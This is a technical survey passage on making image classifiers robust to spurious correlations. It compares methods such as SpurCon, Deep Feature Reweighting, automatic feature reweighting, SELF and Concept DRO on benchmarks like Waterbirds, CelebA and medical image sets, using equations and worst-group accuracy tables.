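The second part is lowest when the two gradients point the same way, meaning a step that helps with the old images also helps with the new ones. If the new batch is mostly waterbirds on land, relying more on the background helps with the old images but hurts with the new ones, while relying on the bird helps with both.

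The table gives accuracy only on images whose background matches the wrong class, in a version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of each kind of bird.

| How the model selects images | New images mixed in | New images kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Lowest confidence | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| Uncertain and varied (BADGE) | 39.1% | 69.0% |

With the new images mixed in, BADGE did worse than random selection, despite finding far more minority images. Meta-learning raised BADGE's accuracy by 30 points. Part of this gain may come from extra weight, since each batch of 100 new images counts as much as the 4,500 initial images, giving a new image 45 times the weight of an initial one. Chew and Wang's baseline weights all images equally, so the experiment can't separate the effect of meta-learning from that of extra weight. But extra weight can't explain the 14-point gain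 with random selection, because a random batch has roughly the same correlation as the initial set.

The method needs no group labels for training, but its 69.0% is well below what SSA and SLIM achieve with a few dozen group labels. The comparison is rough because Chew and Wang used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and did not tune its settings. A full run took 14 hours, compared with five for ordinary active learning.

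### SpurCon: ten images per group

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, estimate the missing labels without training a predictor. An expert picks and labels 10 images from each group, which makes 40 images for two classes and two attribute values. A large pretrained network turns each image into a vector $\mathbf z$. For natural photographs this network is CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and for medical images it is a biomedical version, BiomedCLIP. SpurCon averages the 20 vectors for each attribute value $s$ to get a prototype $\boldsymbol\mu^{(s)}$, then gives every other image the value with the most similar prototype:

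$$\boldsymbol\mu^{(s)} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathbf z_i^{(s)}, \qquad \hat s(x) = \arg\max_s\ \cos\big(\mathbf z(x), \boldsymbol\mu^{(s)}\big)$$

Each Waterbirds prototype averages ten waterbirds and ten landbirds. Because the classes are balanced, the birds largely cancel out, and the difference between the prototypes is mostly the background.

SpurCon then keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains a small network on top. Training pulls images of the same class together, most strongly when they come from the same patient but differ in the spurious attribute. A linear classifier makes the final prediction. Waterbirds has no patients, so Nadir and colleagues used the bird's species instead. Species is useful extra information about the core feature, and the count of 40 labels does not include it.

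Spread Spurious Attribute also reports results on two medical image datasets. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the spurious attribute is a medical device, such as the tube used to treat it. In ISIC 2020, the task is to detect malignant skin lesions, and the spurious attribute is a ruler in the photograph. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

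| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the pretrained features | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Same, reweighted by estimated groups | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

Most of the gain on the medical images comes from the estimated labels, since simply reweighting a linear classifier with them takes CheXpert from 35.6% to 71.0%. SpurCon's extra training adds two points on CheXpert and six on ISIC. SpurCon also beat Just Train Twice, which reached 57.3% on CheXpert and 51.0% on ISIC. Part of that gap is due to the features, because Just Train Twice used a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs.

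The plain classifier's worst-group accuracy of zero on ISIC comes mostly from class imbalance, not rulers. Its average accuracy was 98.2%, equal to the share of benign lesions in the test set, so it did no better on average than calling every lesion benign. Reweighting corrects the imbalance as well as the spurious correlation. The smallest test group, malignant lesions with a ruler, has only 27 images, so one image changes its accuracy by 3.7 points.

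### When spreading fails

The first danger is having too few labelled minority images. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), a simpler method developed at the same time as SSA, trains its predictor only on the labelled images. It proves a bound on worst-group error, part of which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$, where $m_{\min}$ is the number of labelled images in the smallest group, so halving that part takes four times as many of these images. SSA's results fit the idea that the size of the smallest group matters more than the total number of labels. Its 60 Waterbirds labels include about seven waterbirds on land and its 993 CelebA labels include about eight blond men, and worst-group accuracy was almost the same on the two datasets. As with Just Train Twice, so few labels are enough for Waterbirds only because its validation set is balanced.

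A developer can also avoid predicting the missing labels. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) compares one such method, Worst-off DRO, with group DRO on partly labelled data. Worst-off DRO was more accurate on the minority group for several amounts of labelled data, but its accuracy levelled off as labels were added. Group DRO kept improving until it matched the result with full labels.

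Spreading also fails when the features don't separate the attribute. SpurCon's estimates had an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on CheXpert but only 80.9% for rulers on ISIC. Even estimates with a high AUC can be poor for the group that matters. By the dataset's own labels, 690 of the CheXpert training and validation images show a collapsed lung without a device, yet SpurCon placed only 307 images in that group, so it mislabelled at least 383 of the 690, or 56%. The AUC probably stays high because nearly all the other images of collapsed lungs show a device, so signs of the disease help to rank the images correctly. Xuan and colleagues note that SLIM's heatmaps can't isolate a cue such as colour or lighting, which has no particular place in the image.

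*Noisy labels* undo the balancing that the labels make possible. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* derives how much. Suppose that each of two equal minority groups has a true share $\pi_0$ of the data and that annotators get the attribute wrong with probability $p$. The share that appears to belong to each minority group is

$$\tilde\pi = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right),$$

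and after a developer balances the apparent groups, each true minority group has a share of

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\tilde\pi} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4(\frac12 - \tilde\pi)}.$$

With correct labels this is 25%. The table shows the calculation for a dataset like the simplified Waterbirds, where 5% of images are in the minority groups.

| Wrong attribute labels | True minority share after balancing, both groups | Log-odds from the background |
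|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 25% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.63 |
| 20% | 9% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.94 |

The paper proves in a simplified linear model that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly to the ERM level as the noise approaches 50%. Error rates between 5% and 20% are realistic, since almost one in five of Xuan and colleagues' workers disagreed with the most common answer about a Waterbirds background. Taking a majority vote among several people would reduce the errors but multiply the number of labels needed.

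Averaging makes SpurCon's prototypes fairly resistant to annotators' mistakes. If a fraction $p$ of the images behind each prototype have the wrong label, the difference between the two prototypes shrinks to $1-2p$ times its original length but, on average, keeps its direction. In Nadir and colleagues' test on ISIC, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.0% with 10% of the expert's labels wrong, and to 58.9% with 20% wrong. When the errors were instead in the estimated labels, which are not averaged afterward, the same error rates gave 60.8% and 54.7%. The 54.7% is below the reweighted linear classifier's 58.6%, although results varied by about four points between runs.

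Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, found that when only some images had group labels, some existing methods for making classifiers fair across demographic groups performed worse than ordinary training that used every image and ignored the groups. Their method also trains a group predictor, but replaces its low-confidence predictions with random labels.

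## Deep Feature Reweighting: retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) uses the same validation labels as Spread Spurious Attribute but doesn't train a new network. It keeps the ERM-trained network and fits only a new final layer, using equal numbers of images from every group.

A ResNet-50 turns an image $x$ into 2,048 numbers, its features $z(x)$, and the final layer combines them into a score, $w\cdot z(x)+b$. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that the features learned by ERM describe the bird well even when the predictions follow the background. If they are right, ERM's mistake is in $w$, which gives the background features too much weight, and retraining the last layer can correct it.

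### Evidence that the features are there

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images whose background matches the class | Birds on scenery | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
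| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, the biased networks recognized birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. The score for a full image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Bayes' rule adds the two sources of evidence in the same way, so reducing the weight on the background should fix most of the errors. When the task was instead to name the background, the bird was the misleading cue, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the bird present and 93.1% without it.

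These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so they may have already learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten zero or one above a harder object. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of images, a new final layer could classify the lower object almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit.

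When the correlation was 100%, the original networks got every image in their worst group wrong. Retraining still reached 99% when the lower object was a handwritten seven or nine. The control was a network trained only on the zeros and ones, with a new final layer for the lower object. It scored 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Retraining the original networks did no better than this control on clothes and vehicles, so at this correlation only the digit experiment shows that the network had learned the core feature.

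Group DRO's features are no better than ERM's. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they gave both networks a new final layer, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method that balanced groups or classes during full training beat ERM by more than one or two points after this step. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from its final layer.

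### The procedure

1. Train a network with ERM on the training set, using no group labels.
2. Run the held-out images through the frozen network, record their features, and scale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a new final layer to this balanced set $\hat D$ by regularized logistic regression.
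5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With the class coded as $y=\pm1$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y\,(w\cdot z(x)+b)}\right)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty matters because the layer has 2,048 weights and Waterbirds supplies only about 500 balanced images. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. To choose $\lambda$, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set, compare seven values of $\lambda$ on the other half, and then refit on the whole set. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85%, and averaging three fits raised this to 88.6%.

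The next table compares four arrangements, with worst-group accuracy and, for the retrained versions, the size of the balanced set.

| Network trained on | New layer fitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | No new layer (ERM) | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| All training images | Validation images | 92.9% (532 images) | 88.3% (728) |
| All training images | The same training images | 90.2% (224) | 80.7% (5,548) |
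| Training images without the minority groups | Training images with the minority groups | 89.9% (224) | 89.0% (5,548) |

Standard DFR, in the second row, closely matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy with about a fifth of the group labels on Waterbirds and a ninth on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

On CelebA, retraining the last layer on 728 new images worked much better than retraining it on 5,548 images that the network had already trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network fits its own training images, so its features for a blond man in the training set differ from those for a new one. The network in the last row was trained without any blond men until its last layer was refitted, and it did better than the network trained on all of them. Minority images can evidently be more useful for retraining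 the last layer than for training the whole network.

Retraining more of the network didn't help. On CelebA, replacing the last block of layers gave 83.0%, and training every layer from scratch on the balanced set gave 77.8%. The starting network needs little tuning. Retraining the last layer of one poorly configured ERM network raised its Waterbirds score from 24.1% to 88.0%.

### How the smallest group limits the balanced set

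With $K$ groups, the balanced set has $K\,n_{\min}$ images, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of labelled images in the smallest group. If that group makes up a fraction $\pi$ of all $n$ labelled images, the balanced set has $K\pi n$ images.

| Held-out set | Group-labelled images | Smallest group | Balanced set | Share used in each fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds validation set | 1,199 | 133 | 532 | 44% |
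| Waterbirds, if it had the training mix | 1,199 | 14 | 56 | 5% |
| CelebA validation set | 19,867 | 182 | 728 | 4% |

CelebA has nearly 17 times as many labelled images as Waterbirds, but its balanced set is only 1.4 times as large. Labelling another thousand women with dark hair would not enlarge that set, because the smallest group, the 182 blond men, limits its size. Averaging ten fits lets the method use more images from the larger groups. A given blond woman has about a 48% chance of appearing in at least one of the ten draws, though the same blond men appear in all of them.

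Instead of discarding most images, one can draw from each group with equal probability. This avoids the formal limit but adds no variety to the smallest group, because it only repeats the same blond men more often. Kirichenko and colleagues got just 67.7% on CelebA this way. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) got 87.0%, against 88.1% with subsampling. They used a fixed penalty on the squared weights and a different training schedule, so the 67.7% probably reflects how Kirichenko and colleagues trained the layer more than the sampling itself.

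The number of minority images matters. LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 images from each CelebA group and replaced half of the blond men with blond women, which lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.7% to 83.7%.

A developer who already has class labels can collect fewer group labels. To build one balanced set from the CelebA validation images, the developer would have to label gender for all 3,056 blond faces but only about 370 others. That is roughly 3,400 labels in total, still about 19 for every blond man found.

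### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, remove the group labels from the retraining step. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and uses the other 20% to adjust the last layer. Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the first network gives to the correct class of held-out image $i$, and $n_{y_i}$ the number of held-out images in that class. The image's weight is

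$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}.$$

The first factor balances the classes and the second favours images on which the network did badly. At $\gamma = 0$ only the class balancing remains. At $\gamma = 4.4$, a waterbird on land with $\hat p = 0.05$ has 63 times the weight of a waterbird on water with $\hat p = 0.99$. AFR computes the weights once, then minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(x_i,y_i;\phi) + \lambda\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_2^2,$$

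where $\phi$ stands for the last layer's weights and $\hat\phi$ for their values after ERM. The second term keeps the layer from drifting too far towards the difficult images.

Like Just Train Twice, AFR uses a network's mistakes as a clue to which images belong to minority groups. But it uses mistakes on images the network wasn't trained on, so the network can be an ordinary, fully trained one instead of one stopped early. AFR adds about 6% to ERM's running time, while Just Train Twice roughly triples it.

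Qiu and colleagues report each Waterbirds group's share of the weight at $\gamma=4.4$. Each image count below is a fifth of that group's training images.

| Group | Held-out images, approximately | Share of images | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 73% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 37 | 4% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | 11 | 1% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | 211 | 22% | 31% |

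Waterbirds now carry 57% of the weight on land and 67% on water, so the background is only a weak predictor of the class. Just Train Twice reached almost exactly the same balance by repeating its error set. However, about 11 photographs carry nearly a third of the weight, so by the usual formula for effective sample size, $1/\sum_i\mu_i^2$, the 959 held-out images are equivalent to at most about 100 equally weighted ones.

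AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, compared with the 86.7% and 81.1% originally reported for Just Train Twice. On CelebA, the same retraining reached 86% when true group labels were used to set the weights. AFR falls short of that because low confidence doesn't single out blond men. At the ERM accuracies Liu and colleagues reported, a network would misclassify about 146 of the 277 blond men in a fifth of the training set, but also about 500 of the 4,576 blond women. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either.

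Like its competitors, AFR uses group labels on the validation set to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that five group-labelled images were enough for nearly the full gain, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. Five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups, so most of the gain must have come from the choice of candidate settings. The values of $\gamma$ they tried ran from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds and from 1 to 3 on CelebA. In runs without tuning, $\gamma=8$ gave 84.1% on Waterbirds but 61.0% on CelebA, where $\gamma=2$ gave 81.1%. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't know which range to search, and would need more than five labels to find out.

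### SELF: choosing images on which two models disagree

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from LaBonte and colleagues, needs class labels for only 20, 100 or 500 held-out images, whereas AFR needs one for every held-out image. SELF compares the predictions of the final ERM network with those of a second model, picks the images where they differ most, and finetunes the existing last layer on those images with the classes balanced. The second model can be a copy of the network saved early in training, or the same network with some of its last-layer inputs randomly switched off (*dropout*).

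A simple linear model shows why disagreement should find minority images. Suppose both models compute

$$f(x)=\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x)+\beta\,\phi_{\text{spu}}(x)+\text{other terms},$$

with the same features, the same other terms and the same total $\alpha+\beta$. If one model has a larger $\beta$ by $\Delta$, its $\alpha$ is smaller by $\Delta$, and the two outputs differ by

$$|\Delta|\;\big|\phi_{\text{core}}(x)-\phi_{\text{spu}}(x)\big|.$$

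For a waterbird on water, the bird and background features have the same sign and partly cancel in the difference between the two models. For a waterbird on land, they have opposite signs and add up. If the bird feature has size 1 and the background feature has size 1.5, the models differ by $0.5|\Delta|$ on water and $2.5|\Delta|$ on land. These values are the same whichever model relies more on the background. Methods based on mistakes, by contrast, need a first model that does badly on the minority groups.

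The table compares ways of choosing the images from half of the validation set (600 images for Waterbirds and 9,934 for CelebA). The last column gives the share of chosen images that come from the groups where ERM does worst (the two minority groups on Waterbirds and blond men on CelebA).

| Images used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | Worst-group share, Waterbirds / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
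| All, classes balanced | 92.6 ± 0.8% | 73.7 ± 2.8% | 50% / 1% before balancing |
| Random selection | 91.1 ± 1.9% | 80.2 ± 6.4% | about 50% / 1% |
| Highest loss | 92.6 ± 0.8% | 83.0 ± 6.1% | 45% / 25% |
| Disagreement with dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5% | 85.7 ± 1.6% | 55% / 13% |
| Disagreement with early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3% | 83.9 ± 0.9% | 67% / 2% |
| DFR, using group labels | 92.4 ± 0.9% | 87.0 ± 1.1% | 50% / 25% after balancing |

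We can learn little about selection from the Waterbirds column, because half the validation images are from minority groups and even random selection works. On CelebA, selecting images by disagreement comes within a few points of DFR. But random selection beats class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set by 6.5 points, so much of SELF's gain there may come from other differences. SELF finetunes briefly on a few images and chooses the learning rate and number of images by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, while class-balanced retraining used fixed settings and no group labels.

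SELF's label count should include those tuning labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that performance held up when they kept only 1% of them, which left six images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. So few labels may have been enough because the search covered only three set sizes, three learning rates and three versions of the second model.

### Was it a free lunch?

The simplest version in that table, *class-balanced last-layer retraining*, led to a surprising claim. LaBonte and colleagues divided the ordinary training set at random, trained a network on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the other 5% with the classes balanced. Both parts had the same mix of groups, and nobody used a group label even to choose settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1%, compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" and left the explanation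 open. (On Waterbirds the figures were 72.6% and 72.4%, so there the split gained nothing.)

Hill and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who made that claim, tried to explain it in 2025. Their first idea combined two known effects. In *neural collapse*, long training makes the features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average, which the majority group dominates. Held-out images don't collapse in this way, so a new final layer fitted to them might find a fairer boundary, especially if gradient descent steered it towards the largest margin.

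They tested for collapse with the quantity

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ measures how far features spread around their class averages, and $\Sigma_R$ measures how far the class averages lie apart. (The dagger marks a generalized inverse.) Collapse means that this quantity approaches zero. It dropped in the first few passes and then levelled off, even when training ran for more than three times the usual length. Its values on training and held-out images stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

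The part of the idea about margins had no better support, because the retrained last layer still hadn't reached the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance, setting the ratio of minority to majority images within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the total sizes fixed and the classes equal in size. The ERM models they used for comparison also trained on the held-out images, so retraining had no advantage in data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. Across these settings, the accuracies of ERM and retraining had an average correlation of about 0.93 on Waterbirds, while the correlations on CelebA ranged from 0.35 to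 0.93.

The same pattern appeared on the unmodified benchmarks. Retraining did not clearly beat ERM on any of four datasets when neither stage used class balancing and both had the same mix of groups. The 2023 results had already suggested this. Retraining without class balancing gave 41.9% on CelebA, no better than ERM, but 88.0% on Waterbirds, where the groups are far better balanced in the validation set than in the training set.

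Most of the gain therefore had sources other than last-layer retraining itself. On Waterbirds, the large gain came from the balanced validation set. On CelebA, balancing the classes also raises the share of blond men, and the baseline was weak because LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during full training by sampling the rarer class more often, which does badly on CelebA when training runs long. Training only a final layer on frozen features avoids that instability, so retraining recovered roughly what a well-balanced ERM model would have achieved.

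Hill and colleagues explain AFR in the same way, since its weights make the held-out set more balanced without group labels. They conclude that retraining methods without those labels probably can't outperform DFR. A few results don't fit this explanation well. One combination of balancing schemes on CelebA, and two on a text dataset, beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. SELF's early-copy version also scored 83.9% from a selection with only 2% blond men. Both teams suggest that the particular images selected may matter too, but neither has isolated that effect.

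Setting aside part of the training data and retraining the last layer has little value on its own. Developers can still use it to apply whatever balancing the available labels allow, and it takes little effort because only the held-out images need balancing.

### When the network lacks the core feature

A new final layer can only recombine the features it receives. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by removing either the ImageNet pretraining or the training on the benchmark. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

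| ImageNet pretraining | Trained on the benchmark | Waterbirds after DFR | CelebA after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| No | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Yes | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Without pretraining, the 4,795 Waterbirds images were too few to learn what distinguishes the birds, and DFR did little better than guessing. CelebA's 162,770 faces were enough to learn hair colour from scratch. A network pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on a Waterbirds image came within about four points of the full method, so ImageNet supplies most of the useful features. A larger network, ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the bird types as classes, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of how well a method learns features. The claim that ERM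 learns core features despite the spurious correlation needs the same caution, because on Waterbirds ERM mostly has to preserve features the network already has.

In tests of dozens of pretrained networks, those with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of satellite images. With a ConvNeXt Large network, DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, more than any change of training method had achieved with a ResNet-50. Choosing a better starting network requires no group labels, but the network's pretraining must have covered something relevant to the task.

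DFR's results are less favourable on hospital images. Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR often failed to improve the original network on X-rays of collapsed lungs, where a chest drain is the spurious cue. They suspect the network's original last layer already weighted the features well. Qiu and colleagues tested pneumonia X-rays from two sources and measured worst-group accuracy of 4.4% with ERM, 56.0% with AFR and 59.8% with DFR.

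A very strong correlation can also damage the features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to sort coloured digits into five classes. When 95% of the training digits had their class's usual colour, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When 99.5% did, DFR raised it from zero to only 80.4%.

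Sometimes the network computes the core feature but discards it before the final layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to a selection of features from every layer, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The method has to select among the features because the extra ones make it easier to overfit a small balanced set.

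## Concept DRO: a small set of outside images in place of group labels

Last-layer retraining and Spread Spurious Attribute both need the spurious attribute labelled on some images from the developer's own dataset. Concept DRO instead uses pictures of the attribute itself. For a bird classifier, the developer collects about 50 pictures of forests and 50 of lakes and oceans, from a search engine, another dataset or an image generator, and does not label the backgrounds in the training or validation set. *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as one version of a broader framework, *Concept Correction*, in which a small *concept set* of images from any source represents one attribute. Any training method that needs group labels can use the ones inferred from the concept set.

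The pictures don't have to show birds or have anything to do with the task. A developer who collected male and female faces for a hair-colour classifier could reuse them for one that distinguishes doctors from nurses.

### From pictures to group labels

1. Train a network with ERM on the training set. The network will depend on the background, which is helpful here, because its features must then represent the background well.
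2. Run the land pictures, the water pictures and all the training and validation images through the network, and record the features $z(x)$ that enter its final layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the land pictures (the concept set) from the water pictures (the contrasting set). Its weight vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards land. This vector is the *concept activation vector* (CAV).
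4. Score every training and validation image by the cosine similarity between its features and the CAV:

$$s(x) = \frac{v\cdot z(x)}{\|v\|\,\|z(x)\|}$$

5. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the scores. Images that more probably belong to the higher curve get the label "land", and the rest get "water".
6. Combine these labels with the class labels to form pseudo-groups, and run group DRO on them. The inferred labels on the validation set determine which saved version of the network to keep.

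CAVs come from research on explaining classifiers. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 2018 method that measures how much a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, influences a prediction such as "zebra". The paper also describes a simpler way to compute a CAV, by subtracting the average features of the contrasting set from those of the concept set.

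Step 5 is needed because outside pictures differ from the training images in more than the background. A generated forest has no bird pasted onto it, for example, so the cut-off that separates the two sets of pictures may be wrong for photographs with birds. Concept DRO keeps only the direction from the linear classifier and lets the dataset's own images set the cut-off. The mixture models the scores as

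$$p(s) = \pi_L\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_L,\sigma_L^2) + \pi_W\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_W,\sigma_W^2),$$

where $\pi_L$ and $\pi_W$ are the shares of land and water images. If both curves have the same spread $\sigma$, the cut-off is

$$s^* = \frac{\mu_L+\mu_W}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_L-\mu_W}\ln\frac{\pi_L}{\pi_W}.$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 74% of the images have land backgrounds. With means of $0.7$ and $-0.7$ and a spread of $0.3$, the cut-off would be about $-0.07$, slightly in favour of land.

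SpurCon, from Nadir and colleagues, labels images in much the same way. If its average "land" and "water" vectors have the same length, this is equivalent to scoring each image along the difference between them with a cut-off of zero. A fixed cut-off is safer for SpurCon than for Concept DRO because SpurCon's labelled images come from the dataset itself.

An attribute with more than two values needs a CAV for each value. For five colours, Concept DRO contrasts each colour with the other four and assigns a random colour to any image that matches none of the CAVs.

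### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network has only two features. The first is positive for a waterbird's shape and negative for a landbird's. The second, the background feature, is positive for land scenery and negative for water. The developer supplies four pictures without birds, with features $(0.3, 1)$ and $(-0.3, 1)$ for land and $(0.3, -1)$ and $(-0.3, -1)$ for water. The horizontal axis separates the land pictures from the water pictures, so the CAV is $(0, 1)$, and an image's score depends on the ratio of its background feature to the length of its feature vector.

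Now suppose the land pictures contain landbirds and the water pictures contain waterbirds. The two sets are then centred on $(-0.75, 1)$ and $(0.75, -1)$. If the pictures scatter equally in every direction, the CAV tilts to $(-0.6, 0.8)$.

| Training image | Features | Score, pictures without birds | Score, pictures with birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | $(-1, 1.2)$ | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Landbird on water | $(-1.2, -0.8)$ | −0.55 | 0.06 |
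| Waterbird on land | $(1.2, 0.8)$ | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Waterbird on water | $(1, -1.2)$ | −0.77 | −1.00 |

With a cut-off at zero, the first CAV labels all four backgrounds correctly. The tilted CAV gets both minority images wrong, although it separates the majority images more clearly than the first. In a dataset like Waterbirds, its labels would still be right for 95% of the images, but they would be the same as the class labels, so group DRO could balance only the classes.

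A concept set can therefore do harm if its images also carry information about the class. Nadir and colleagues avoid this by choosing equal numbers of images from each class. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023), an earlier method that also uses a concept set instead of attribute labels, takes its CelebA concept images only from celebrities with brown hair. The same precaution may matter for generated faces. If an image generator draws most women as blond and most men as dark-haired, the gender CAV will tilt towards hair colour and mislabel blond men. Yang and colleagues do not report the hair colours of their generated faces.

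### Results on three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues generated their concept images for Waterbirds and CelebA with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts. For Waterbirds, they generated 25 images from each of four prompts: "A photo of bamboo trees" and "A photo of broadleaf trees" for land, and "A photo of ocean" and "A photo of lake" for water. For CelebA, they generated 50 female and 50 male celebrity faces. The third benchmark was a set of handwritten digits in five classes, where 99.5% of the training images in each class have that class's usual colour. Each of the five colours had a concept set of 50 recoloured digits.

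The table gives worst-group accuracy. GEORGE needs no group labels because it clusters the network's features within each class and treats the clusters as groups.

| Method | Information about groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 62.6 ± 0.3% | 47.7 ± 2.1% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2 ± 2.0% | 54.9 ± 1.9% | 76.4 ± 2.3% |
| Concept DRO | 100 outside images (250 for digits) | 88.8 ± 0.2% | 88.0 ± 0.7% | 69.3 ± 2.7% |
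| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of validation labels | 87.1 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 1.1% | not tested |
| Just Train Twice | all validation labels | 83.8 ± 1.2% | 81.5 ± 1.7% | 74.5 ± 2.4% |
| Group DRO | all training and validation labels | 89.9 ± 0.6% | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.7 ± 1.0% |

On both photograph datasets, Concept DRO came within about a point of the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with full labels. Its average accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.0% for group DRO and 97.3% for ERM, and 90.8% on CelebA, compared with 93.9% for group DRO and 94.9% for ERM.

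The abstract's largest claimed gain, 33.1 points, is over GEORGE on CelebA, and it depends heavily on the version of GEORGE. With features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, GEORGE reaches 87.3% on CelebA, although its own selection rule would not have picked those features. On Waterbirds, it reaches 83.3% when it uses the balanced validation set without reweighting it to the training mix. Against these results, Concept DRO's lead shrinks to 0.7 points on CelebA and 5.5 on Waterbirds.

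On the coloured digits, Concept DRO scored seven points below GEORGE and also trailed every method that used group labels. Yang and colleagues attribute GEORGE's success to how easily colour and shape separate into clusters. They don't explain why their own method did worse, but the small size of some groups may be the reason. Each class has about 9,600 training images, and only about ten of them have any given unusual colour. If ten others get that colour's label by mistake, about half of the pseudo-group will be wrong.

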